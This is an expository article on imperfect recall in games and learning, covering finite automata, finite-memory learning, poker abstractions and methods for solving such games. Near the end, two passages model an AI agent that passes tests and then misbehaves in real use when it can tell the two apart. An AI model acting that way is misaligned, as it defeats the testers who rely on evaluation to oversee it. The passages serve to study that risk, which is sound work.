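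The proof is by contradiction. If some equilibrium gave clearly lower payoffs, Ann could pretend to be someone who always goes right. Carol would conclude that Ann follows a fixed rule and would experiment to find out which one. She would learn that going right is best. Ann would therefore gain by pretending, so the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

Carol is willing to experiment only because the possible rules depend only on recent moves. If a rule might punish her forever for a single wrong move, she might keep playing left. Ann and Carol themselves remember everything, and the limit on recall applies only to the rule-followers they imagine. The theorem does not cover mixed equilibria or the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

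Aumann and Sorin also recall a calculation from 1978 that first suggested a link between short memory and cooperation. Players in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma could respond only to the opponent's last move, which left each with eight strategies. Repeatedly removing strategies that were never better than some alternative and sometimes worse left only tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. At the time, nobody had a theoretical explanation for this.

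### When every state has a price

The limits so far are exogenous. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein 1986) instead lets players choose machines of any size. When two machines earn the same average payoff, players prefer the one with fewer states, counting states it never uses.

Even this tiny penalty rules out the equilibrium in which both players use Grim. Neither machine ever enters its hostile state, so each player would do better by removing it. Under a fixed limit, players have no such reason to drop a state that serves only as a threat. In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) describe the resulting change in the set of equilibria as a "striking discontinuity".

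Cooperation is still possible in a Nash equilibrium if the players use the punishment state at the beginning:

| State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening (start) | Defect | Opening | Friendly |
| Friendly | Cooperate | Friendly | Opening |

When two of these machines play each other, they defect in the first round and then cooperate forever, so each earns a long-run average of 3. A player who switched to a one-state machine that always defects would earn 1 and 4 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5. If each state reduces a player's payoff by c per round, the player does at least as well by keeping both states when 3 − 2c is at least 2.5 − c, which means c is at most 1/2.

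Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, find the highest cost at which any Nash equilibrium leads to lasting cooperation. Their machines open with N rounds of defection, which serve as a password. The highest cost is the maximum over N of

[N(R − P) − (T − R)] / [N(N + 1)].

With the payoffs above, this is 1/2, for a password of either one round or two.

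Rubinstein's own solution also lets players replace their machines during play. After the first round, both machines stay in the friendly state and no longer need the opening state, so the players would remove it. Rubinstein proves that cooperation cannot be the outcome under this stricter test. The players either always defect or end up in a cycle of exploiting each other in turn.

### Choosing a machine before the game

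In the equilibria with fixed limits, players choose their machines before the game and cannot replace them. If Ann could switch machines in round 100, even a one-state machine that always defects would earn her 1 more. If both players could reconsider whenever they liked and knew the round number, cooperation would unravel from the last round backward.

But Ann needs to have counted the rounds to know that it is round 100. Suppose she knows only that her machine is in its friendly state. With frequency beliefs, she thinks each of the 100 rounds is equally likely. Switching to permanent defection would gain 1 now and lose 2 in every later round. On average 49.5 rounds remain, so she would expect a net loss of 98. The best alternative with fewer than 100 states cooperates for 98 more rounds and then defects. It gains 1 if she is now in round 2, loses 1 if she is in round 1, and otherwise has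 no effect, so she expects to break even and has no reason to change her plan.

So it is reasonable to ignore changes of plan if the memory limit applies to the player as well as the machine. Ben-Porath suggests another interpretation, in which players have unlimited abilities but use limited devices, such as computers, to carry out their strategies. Then the equilibrium depends on the players being unable to intervene. That restriction is plausible for someone who submits a program to a tournament, but less so for a firm that can change its pricing software at any time.

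Both interpretations leave out the difficulty of choosing a machine. Ben-Porath assumes that players can consider every strategy within the limit, although finding the best one may be much harder than carrying it out.

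## Learning with a fixed number of memory states

A machine with few states can also model a single learner with no opponent. Suppose Ann has a coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and she initially thinks both equally likely. She watches a long series of tosses and must eventually say which coin it is. If she could count heads, she would eventually be almost certain, but she has only m memory states. After each toss she moves to another state or stays put, following a rule that depends only on her current state and the toss. Her answer also depends only on her state. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) worked out how low the long-run probability of a wrong answer can be.

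### A learner who cannot count the tosses

Each memory state is an information set that Ann visits repeatedly, so she is absentminded, like the machines in the previous section. In *Learning with Bounded Memory in Games*, Monte (2014) notes the same about a similar player. Ann cannot tell how many tosses she has seen unless she uses some of her states to count them.

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a clock would get around the limit. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) describes a method of Cover's that needs a clock but only four memory states. Ann remembers her current answer and whether the run she is watching is still unbroken. She looks for a run of heads, then a run of tails, and so on, adopting the matching answer whenever she completes a run. She uses the clock to determine how long each run must be.

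Suppose the runs in round i must last about log₂ i tosses. If the coin favours heads, she completes the run of heads with probability about 1/i^0.74 and the run of tails with probability about 1/i^1.32. Summed over all rounds, the probabilities for heads diverge and those for tails converge. She therefore completes infinitely many runs of heads but only finitely many of tails, and from some point on her answer is always right. Koplowitz later showed that three states are enough. Hellman and Cover's learner has no clock, so its rule must stay the same over time.

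### The lowest possible error

For each signal, divide its probability under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second. Let γ be the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. For Ann's coin, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 3/2 for heads and 2/3 for tails, so γ = 9/4. If the hypotheses have prior probabilities π₀ and π₁, the lowest long-run error is

P* = [2√(π₀π₁γ^(m−1)) − 1] / (γ^(m−1) − 1).

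This holds unless one hypothesis is more than γ^(m−1) times as likely as the other from the start, in which case the learner does best to ignore the signals. With equal priors, the formula simplifies to

P* = 1 / (γ^((m−1)/2) + 1).

Ann's error is therefore at least 40% with two states, 31% with three and 16.5% with five. With m states, her odds of being right are at most 1.5^(m−1) to 1, so each extra state multiplies this limit by 1.5. With two states, she can do no better than remember the last toss.

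To see where the limit comes from, put the states in a line and let Ann move one step up on heads and one step down on tails, though not necessarily every time. Let u be the probability that she moves up from state i when she sees heads, and d the probability that she moves down from state i + 1 when she sees tails. In the long run, she must cross between the two states equally often in each direction. If f is the share of time she spends in a state, then

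- f(i) × 0.6u = f(i + 1) × 0.4d if the coin favours heads;
- f(i) × 0.4u = f(i + 1) × 0.6d if it favours tails.

The ratio f(i + 1)/f(i) is therefore 1.5u/d with the first coin and u/(1.5d) with the second. The first ratio is 9/4 times the second, whatever u and d are. Each step up the line multiplies the evidence for heads by γ, so the two ends differ by a factor of γ^(m−1). Splitting this factor evenly between the two answers gives odds of γ^((m−1)/2) at each end. Hellman and Cover proved that no other arrangement of the states does better.

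### Why it helps to leave the ends rarely

The probabilities u and d cancel out of the evidence, but they affect how much time Ann spends in each state. Her answers are least reliable in the middle, so she wants to spend little time there. She can do this by leaving an end state with only a small probability δ after each contrary toss.

With three states and δ = 1, she is in the middle 32% of the time and gives the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. With δ = 0.1, these figures fall to 4% and 31.6%. As δ shrinks further, the error approaches 30.8%. But if δ is zero, she stays forever at the first end she reaches, and her error rises to 40%. So in general no optimal rule exists, although some rules come as close to the limit as one likes.

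| Memory states | Never leave an end | Leave at every contrary toss | Leave very rarely (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 36.8% | 30.8% |
| 5 | 30.8% | 27.5% | 16.5% |
| 9 | 16.5% | 14.2% | 3.8% |

If signals differ in strength, the near-optimal rule changes memory state only on the strongest signal for each hypothesis. Suppose half of Ann's signals are right 60% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, and she can tell them apart. With three states, she can bring her error down to 5.9% if she changes state only on the stronger signals, but no lower than 15.5% if she treats all signals alike. She can ignore the weak signals because more strong ones will come.

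A random draw contains no information about the coin, but it helps Ann by letting her wait without counting. Suppose the coin lands heads either once in 100 tosses or once in 10,000, and she has two states. If she remembers only the last toss, it is almost always tails in either case, and she is wrong nearly half the time. If she instead moves to the state "once in 100" whenever she sees heads, and leaves it with probability 1/1,000 at each tails, she stays there for about a thousand tails and her error falls to 9%. Hellman and Cover (1971) proved in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that the memory saved has no upper limit. For any number of states m, there are problems in which every m-state machine without randomness is wrong almost half the time, while a two-state machine with randomness is almost always right.

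For any single problem, however, a machine without randomness can perform as well as a randomized one if it has enough extra states. Martin Hellman's *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (1972) showed that it needs at most a fixed multiple of the randomized machine's states, although the multiple may be very large for some problems. Berg and colleagues designed one such machine, which changes its answer only after a long unbroken run of heads or tails. The run is a rare event like Ann's random draw, but the machine needs extra states to track it.

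### Biases from an optimal rule

Under Hellman and Cover's rule, a learner who reaches either of the two extreme memory states rarely leaves it. Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, uses this to explain several mistakes that psychologists have observed in people's judgment. In Wilson's 2003 draft, the learner has a small chance η of having to answer immediately before each signal, and earns 1 for a right answer. The learner chooses a starting state, a rule for moving between states, and an answer for each state.

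When η is close to zero and Ann has an odd number of states, at least three, her best rule is to start in the middle and move one step with each toss until she reaches an end. The probability that she leaves an end after a contrary toss shrinks with η, but much more slowly. For example, if η is one in a million and that probability is one in a thousand, she leaves an end hundreds of times before she has to answer. As η approaches zero, her error approaches Hellman and Cover's limit.

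With five states, Ann's probability that the coin favours heads is about 16.5%, 31%, 50%, 69% or 83.5%, depending on her state. These are the beliefs of somebody who remembers exactly four tosses, of which none, one, two, three or four were heads. Several biases follow:

- **Overconfidence and underconfidence.** After a single toss of heads, Ann is 69% sure that the coin favours heads, when she should be 60% sure. Her belief is correct on average over all her visits to that state, but too strong on the first. After ten more heads than tails she should be 98% sure, but she can never be more than 83.5% sure.
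- **First impressions.** If she sees two heads and then two tails, she moves to the top and almost certainly stays there. If the tails come first, she gets stuck at the bottom. Somebody who remembered all four tosses would say 50% in both cases.
- **Polarisation.** Suppose Ann starts one step below the middle and Bob one step above, and both see tails, heads, heads, tails. Ann moves to the bottom at once and ignores the rest. Bob moves down one step, then up two to the top, and ignores the last toss. The evidence was evenly balanced, but each is now surer of their original opinion.

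Wilson compares the last case to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies of whether it deters crime. Nearly everyone became more convinced of what they already believed. The comparison is imperfect because Ann and Bob both know which way each toss points and only fail to act on some tosses, while people in the experiment also seemed to treat flaws in the opposing studies as support for their own side. Wilson's model explains why someone might ignore evidence against their view, but not why they would count it as support.

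The rule is also optimal only for someone who expects many more signals. If Ann thinks she will have to answer tomorrow, she should pay attention even to weak evidence. Wilson replies that people reading a few studies may reasonably expect to keep learning about the subject for years.

According to Wilson's draft, earlier papers on imperfect recall, including those of Piccione and Rubinstein, had only loosely connected limited memory to errors of judgment. Papers that did predict such errors had built in specific assumptions about how people store or interpret information. Wilson assumes only that the learner has a fixed number of states and uses them as well as possible. This is an advance because a single assumption produces several biases that other models had treated separately. It also implies that first impressions should dominate after a few signals, but that after a very long series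 the starting point no longer matters and the latest signals have the most influence.

The assumption of a fixed number of memory states may be the weak point. *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (2025) cites a recent survey of the psychology of memory, which finds that people are limited mainly by what they can retrieve, and less by what they can store. The paper therefore models people who fail to recall some of their experiences, whereas Ann never stores most of hers.

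### Following the rule at every toss

Ann could have reasons to abandon her rule along the way, as the driver did. Wilson checks this with Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiself consistency, under which Ann may change only her present move, and finds that the best rule passes.

At the ends, she sometimes leaves and sometimes stays after the same toss. Suppose she has five states, is at the top and sees tails. Her probability that the coin favours heads falls from 83.5% to 77%. If she steps down, the probability that she reaches the bottom before returning to the top is 12% if the coin favours heads and 42% if it favours tails. The chance that stepping down leads her from the right answer to the wrong one is therefore 0.77 × 0.12, and the chance that it corrects a wrong answer is 0.23 × 0.42. Both are about 9.5%, so she is indifferent between stepping down and staying, like the driver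 whose plan is to leave with probability 1/3, and is willing to let a random draw decide.

Ann's beliefs are frequency beliefs. Every visit to a state has the same chance η of being the one at which she must answer, so her probability of answering in a state is proportional to how often she visits it. This is why her beliefs when she reconsiders agree with the calculation she made at the start. They would disagree if she discounted later payoffs. She would then give little weight to late answers when planning, but once she had started, she would not know the time and would give late visits as much weight as early ones.

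Wilson's 2014 version describes the best rule as an equilibrium of a game in which a new player controls each memory state in each period. These players resemble the agents in Gilboa's version of the driver's problem. As in that problem, a rule can be an equilibrium without being good. For example, if Ann's rule ignores every toss, she holds the same belief in every memory state and gains nothing by changing a single move.

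### When the world keeps changing

The coin has stayed the same so far, but *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory* (Monte and Said, 2010) lets the truth switch between two possibilities with probability α before each new period. If each signal is correct with probability r and α is at least r(1 − r), a learner with two memory states does as well as one who remembers everything.

For signals that are right 60% of the time, this requires α to be at least 24%. Take α = 24% and suppose that Ann remembers everything and is 60% sure of heads. Another heads signal would make her 69% sure, but allowing for a possible switch brings her back to 60%. In the long run, she is therefore never more than 60% sure at the start of a period, and a single contrary signal brings her down to 50% or less, so only the latest signal matters.

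More memory would help when the world changes less often, but Monte and Said find that the best symmetric rule with two states is still to switch at every contrary signal, without any randomness, however rare changes are. They correctly conclude that limited memory need not produce Wilson's biases. However, the contrast with Wilson is weaker than it looks, because Wilson's learner also switches at every contrary signal when there are only two states. The stubbornness appears only with three or more states, when there is a middle state to avoid. Monte and Said (2014) later show in *The value of (bounded) memory in a changing world* that additional memory states may be worth nothing, and may even do harm if the learner cannot leave them unused.

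### Learning about an opponent

Learning changes again when the signals come from an opponent who wants to mislead the learner. In *Learning with Bounded Memory in Games*, the learner repeatedly plays a zero-sum game such as matching pennies. Suppose Ann is the learner and wins when the coins match. Her opponent, Bob, is equally likely to be a committed player who always shows heads or an ordinary player who wants to win. Bob remembers everything, but Ann has only two memory states. After each round, the game ends with probability 1/1,000.

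In one equilibrium, Ann starts in a trusting state and shows heads for as long as Bob does. An ordinary Bob shows tails in the first round and wins. Ann then knows he is ordinary and moves permanently to a distrustful state, in which both play heads or tails with equal probability. She is in the trusting state for one round if Bob is ordinary, but for 1,000 rounds on average if he is committed. With frequency beliefs, she is therefore 99.9% sure in that state that he is committed. She is this sure even in the first round, when the chance is one half, because she does not know that it is the first round.

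If Ann has more memory states and Bob is unlikely enough to be committed, she randomises in the middle of the line instead of at the ends. When Bob shows heads, she moves up only some of the time, which Monte interprets as testing him before she trusts him more. Her opinion then changes rarely but sometimes by too much. This pattern depends on the committed player never showing tails, so that a single tails proves Bob is not committed.

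Economists had shown that a player who pretends to be committed usually cannot keep up the reputation forever, because the other player eventually learns the truth. In *Learning under Bounded Memory*, Monte (2009) finds that in one class of games this result requires the learner to have unlimited memory. If the learner has a fixed number of memory states and the signals are noisy enough, she may learn nothing, and a false reputation can last as long as the game does.

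## Poker programs designed to forget, and how such games are solved

Designers of poker programs face a choice similar to that of the learner in the previous section, which must decide what to keep in a fixed number of memory states, but on a much larger scale. In Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with up to five shared cards, which the dealer reveals over the last three of four betting rounds. Even if hands that differ only by swapping suits count as the same, a program can face about 2.4 billion different hands in the last round, and each can follow many sequences of bets. Designers therefore solve a smaller game, called an abstraction, in which similar hands share an information set.

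### Forgetting the past to see the present more clearly

Suppose a computer has room for 10,000 classes of hand in the last of four rounds. A program that remembers its class from every earlier round can distinguish only ten classes per round, since 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. A program that forgets its earlier classes can use all 10,000 to describe its present hand. Both programs have the same number of information sets in the last round, because each has one for every combination of class and betting sequence.

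The second program still has access to all its cards, but it can't use its hand's apparent strength before the latest cards came. That usually matters less than the hand's current strength, so the exchange can be worthwhile, even though a player with unlimited memory would never make it.

Kevin Waugh and colleagues proposed this kind of abstraction in 2009, in *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*. Earlier researchers had grouped hands manually, and Gilpin and Sandholm had begun to automate the grouping in 2006. In 2014 Ganzfried and Sandholm published a method that groups hands by how they may develop in later rounds and ignores how they developed in earlier ones. According to *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), this method was used in DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, the first programs to match or beat professionals at no-limit hold'em. Libratus beat top players in two-player games,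 and Pluribus did so in games with more players.

### Regret at each information set

Many poker programs find their strategies by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program plays against itself many times. For every action at each information set, it keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy it was using. It then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. If the totals for three actions are 6, 2 and −3, it plays them with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0. In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the average of all its strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium.

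To calculate an action's value, CFR weights each node in the information set by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there, as if the player always chose the moves that lead to it. This is harmless under perfect recall because the player made the same earlier moves on the way to every node in the set. Leaving out the probabilities of those moves therefore changes all the weights by the same factor.

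The weights can be wrong when a player forgets. In the earlier example, Ann sees how a coin landed and may stop and take 2. If she continues, she forgets the result and has to call heads or tails. Her best plan is to stop after heads, continue after tails and call tails, for an average of 3. At the final call, CFR gives each result a weight of 1/2, even if Ann always stops after heads. Calling heads then seems to be worth 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 2 = 0.5, and calling tails 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 6 = −1, so CFR settles on heads. Given that call, Ann should continue after heads and stop after tails, for an average of 2.5. By CFR's measure she has no regret at any single information set, but her best plan would earn 0.5 more.

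Absentmindedness adds another difficulty because, as *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* points out, it makes it unclear whether doing everything to reach an information set means reaching it once or several times.

In *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012), Marc Lanctot and colleagues found a class of forgetful games in which CFR still works. In these well-formed games, a player forgets only differences that no longer matter. The rest of the game must look the same from each of the situations the player can no longer tell apart, with payoffs and the probabilities of other players' moves in fixed proportion. For example, if two players bet after each of two dice rolls and the higher sum wins, a player can safely forget whether a 7 came from 3 and 4 or from 4 and 3. Ann's game is not well-formed, because the forgotten coin determines her payoff.

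If the payoffs match only approximately, the game is skew well-formed. CFR's regret then has an upper bound that depends on the size of the mismatch, but the regret may not shrink to zero. In 2016 Kroer and Sandholm extended the guarantees to games where the chance probabilities also match only approximately.

Poker programmers were already using forgetting when these results appeared, and the results cover only some of the abstractions used in practice. A designer can accept this because the strategy only has to do well in the full game, even if it is not optimal for the forgetful player used as a stand-in.

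### Putting some of the past back

Fu and colleagues argue that poker abstractions have gone too far by ignoring the past completely. They describe a hand by its chances of losing, tying and winning against a random opposing hand once all the shared cards are dealt. The table shows how many classes of hand can be distinguished this way in two-player hold'em.

| Betting round | Different hands | Classes by present chances | Classes by present and past chances |
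|---|---|---|---|
| First | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Second | 1,286,792 | 1,028,325 | 1,123,442 |
| Third | 55,190,538 | 1,850,624 | 37,659,309 |
| Fourth | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 577,366,243 |

All the cards have been dealt by the fourth round, so the present chances show only how many of the opponent's 990 possible hands are better, equal or worse. This leaves fewer classes than in the second or third round. But two hands with the same chances against a random hand may need to be played differently, because an opponent who has kept betting for three rounds probably doesn't hold a random hand.

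KrwEmd, the method named in the paper's title, groups hands by their past and present chances of winning, tying or losing. For each round, it measures the distance between two hands by the least probability it would have to move to turn one hand's chances into the other's. Moving probability from losing to tying counts as one step, and from losing to winning as two. For example, if one hand wins 70% of the time and another 50%, and neither ever ties, the distance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. KrwEmd adds up the distances for all rounds so far, with adjustable weights, and sorts nearby hands into as many groups as the designer has room for. The player may still be unable to tell which group the hand was in earlier, so the abstraction still has imperfect recall.

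Fu and colleagues tested KrwEmd on a smaller game with 40 cards, three betting rounds and three-card hands. They measured exploitability, which is how far a strategy falls short of the game's value against an opponent who knows the strategy and plays the best response, averaged over both players' positions. Methods that ignore the past can distinguish at most 3,957 classes in this game's last round. With the same number of groups, KrwEmd produced less exploitable strategies than those classes did, even with the worst weights tested.

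In a second comparison, every method had 100, 225 and 396 groups in the three rounds. KrwEmd beat both Ganzfried and Sandholm's method and an older one based on average hand strength with each of the four sets of weights tested. The best weights were 16 for the current round, 4 for the one before and 1 for the first. The methods ranked in the same order whether both players used the abstraction during training or only one did.

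Since the number of groups was equal, the comparison shows that keeping some history can be worth the groups it uses up. KrwEmd did best when it weighted the present much more heavily than the past, which supports the original reason for trading away history. Fu and colleagues expect the result to carry over to full hold'em but did not test it. Sorting the hands would be a far larger task there, because the last round has 577 million classes instead of about 51,000.

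### Payoffs as polynomials

Designers of poker programs can choose what the programs forget, but a driver or a team has to accept the information sets as given. Solving such a game therefore requires a method that works for any kind of forgetting. These methods usually start by writing a player's expected payoff as a polynomial in the probabilities of a behaviour strategy. Each end point contributes its payoff multiplied by the probabilities of the moves that lead there.

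*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives an example with three exits. The driver earns 10 at the third exit, 1 at the end of the highway, and nothing at the first two exits. If he continues with probability c at each exit, his expected payoff is

U(c) = 10c²(1 − c) + c³ = 10c² − 9c³.

His expected payoff is highest at c = 20/27 (about 0.74), where it is about 1.83. Always leaving earns nothing, but it passes the single-visit test because a driver who continues just once leaves at the second exit and still gets nothing.

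The translation also works in the other direction. Gimbert and colleagues show how to build a one-player game from any polynomial, such as

3x² + 5xy − 8y² − 1.

A chance move first picks one of the four terms with equal probability. For 5xy, the player then makes one choice at information set X and one at information set Y. If she goes left both times, which happens with probability xy, she earns four times the coefficient, or 20, and otherwise she earns nothing. For 3x², she visits X twice and earns 12 for going left both times. The other two terms work the same way, with payoffs of −32 and −4. Her expected payoff, averaged over the four terms, is the original polynomial.

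Finding a lone player's best strategy is therefore as hard as maximising a polynomial whose variables are probabilities. Suppose an absentminded player names a guest at a party, forgets having done so, and names a guest again. She wins 1 if she has named two different people who know each other. Let k be the size of the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. By a theorem Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965, the most she can earn on average is 1 − 1/k, by naming each member of such a group with equal probability. A computer that could always find her best payoff quickly could also find k quickly, and finding k is NP-hard.

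This game has only two moves, one information set and no chance moves. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best strategy remains NP-hard without absentmindedness, even when no play has more than three moves.

### Settling for a CDT equilibrium

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that a lone player's CDT equilibria are exactly the strategies that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard first-order test in optimisation. These conditions amount to the inequality for CDT equilibria in the section on the penalty kicker. A computer can look for such a strategy by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the strategy in the direction that raises the payoff fastest.

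Finding a CDT equilibrium to moderate precision takes a reasonable amount of time. For very high precision, the problem is at least as hard as any in the class CLS, which lies inside PPAD. But a CDT equilibrium need not be a local maximum, meaning a strategy that no small change would improve, as with the three-exit driver who always leaves. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* points out that even finding a local maximum is NP-hard.

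In February 2026, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* compared several methods on 61 one-player problems, the largest with about 23 million nodes. Some were random, and others were about finding suitable people, such as blood donors, without keeping data on unsuitable ones. One version resembles Battleships played by someone who remembers hits but forgets misses.

A third kind of problem concerns a computer agent that a tester simulates before using it. The agent can't tell a simulation from real use or remember earlier simulations. Suppose the tester runs a first simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. The agent earns nothing if it ever misbehaves in a simulation. In real use, it earns 1 for behaving well and 10 for behaving badly. If it behaves well with probability p each time, its expected payoff is

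(1/5 + 4p/25 + 16p²/25) × (10 − 9p).

The first factor is the chance that the agent reaches real use. The highest payoff is 2.43, at p = 0.55. Always behaving badly is also a CDT equilibrium, with a payoff of 2, and gradient ascent ends up there if it starts with p below 0.02.

The benchmark's main finding concerns regret matching, the rule CFR uses to choose actions. The benchmark applied this rule directly to the derivatives of the payoff instead of using CFR's weights. It compared the rule with gradient ascent, with AMSGrad, which adapts its step sizes, and with Gurobi, a commercial program that looks for the true optimum. Each run could take up to four hours, or twelve on the three largest blood-donor problems.

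| Method | Problems solved to the required precision | Problems with the best value found, including ties |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient ascent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching | 84% | 70% |
| Regret matching, negative totals reset to zero | 90% | 70% |

On a simulation problem with about four million nodes, gradient ascent took 45 minutes and regret matching with resets took 7. The comparison with AMSGrad is closer than the paper's summary suggests. AMSGrad reached the required precision on more problems, though sometimes with a worse strategy. On one search problem it stopped after 23 minutes at a value of 15.87, while regret matching took over two hours to reach 16.36. The paper also reports only AMSGrad's best result from 27 settings on each problem, which favors AMSGrad because regret matching has no settings to adjust.

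None of these faster methods guarantees a good strategy. Suppose an absentminded player makes four choices at one information set and earns 16 only for going left, left, right and right in that order. If she goes left with probability x, she earns 16x²(1 − x)² on average, which peaks at 1 when x is one half. When regret matching starts from any other x strictly between 0 and 1, its first step makes her always go the same way. She then earns nothing, and changing her choice at a single visit would not help, so the method stays there. Gradient ascent finds the peak if it starts close enough.

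### Proving that a strategy is the best

The sum-of-squares method looks for the best strategy together with a proof that nothing beats it. For the original absent-minded driver, whose payoff is V(p) = 4p − 3p², such a proof fits on one line:

4/3 − V(p) = 3(p − 2/3)².

A square is never negative, so no p earns more than 4/3. With three exits, the equation is

4000/2187 − U(c) = (9c + 10/3)(c − 20/27)².

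The first factor is positive because c is a probability, so the driver cannot earn more than 4000/2187, or about 1.83.

In general, the computer looks for the smallest number t for which it can write t minus the payoff as a sum of terms that cannot be negative, such as squares or squares multiplied by probabilities. It may also add terms that equal zero because the probabilities at each information set add up to 1. Once the user limits the degree of the polynomials, a standard technique called semidefinite programming finds the smallest t. This t is an upper bound on the payoff, and it approaches the player's best payoff as the limit is raised.

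*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* proves that a version of the method reaches the exact answer at some finite limit for almost all payoffs. In games without absentmindedness, the number of information sets determines a limit that is always high enough.

The method also extends to games with several players, where a Nash equilibrium may not exist. It finds strategies that satisfy the first-order conditions for all players, then checks whether any player could gain by changing strategy. If so, it adds a condition that rules out these strategies and searches again. It stops when it finds an equilibrium or when no candidates remain, and in the second case it has proved that no equilibrium exists. In games without absentmindedness, the method can include all the necessary conditions from the start and search only once.

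Solving time rises steeply with the size of the problem. In tests with three actions at each information set, problems with two information sets and polynomials of degree 4 took 0.02 seconds on average. Problems with nine information sets took 44 minutes, and those with two information sets but degree 16 took 28 minutes. Some problems in the benchmark have hundreds of information sets.

For comparison, gradient ascent from random starting points reached the best strategy in 71% to 88% of attempts, depending on the size of the problem, but in only about 1% of attempts on some individual problems. Trying 100 starting points will therefore often find the best strategy, but won't show that it is the best. The sum-of-squares method is most useful for small problems where it matters to be certain of that.

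### What restored memory is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* defines the value of recall as the gain in a player's utility from getting perfect recall. For Ann and her coin it is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. The original driver would earn 4 instead of 4/3, and the driver with three exits 10 instead of 1.83.

Remembering can multiply a player's expected payoff by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose a driver who cannot tell exits apart earns 1 for leaving at the last of n exits and nothing otherwise. His best rule is to leave at each exit with probability 1/n, which gives him a probability of (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/n of leaving at the last one. This is about 4% for ten exits and approaches zero as n grows, whereas a driver who could count the exits would always succeed.

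A lone player cannot lose by remembering more, since she can ignore what she remembers. With other players, more memory can hurt everyone, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper suggests simulation games as a natural place to look for more cases. Suppose Bob can test an agent once and use it if it passes. If he uses it and it behaves well, both earn 3. If it behaves badly, the agent earns 4 and Bob loses 1. If he does not use it, both earn nothing.

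If the agent cannot tell the test from real use and behaves well with probability p, it earns p(4 − p) on average when Bob tests it. This average is highest at p = 1, so the agent always behaves well and both earn 3. If the agent remembered the test, it would pass and then misbehave. Bob would foresee this and not use the agent, so both would earn nothing.

The paper also proposes using the value of recall to guide abstraction. A designer could let a program forget the details that would add least to its payoff if remembered. For a poker program, however, the designer would also need to know how much the program could gain by using the same memory to distinguish more finely between its current hands.
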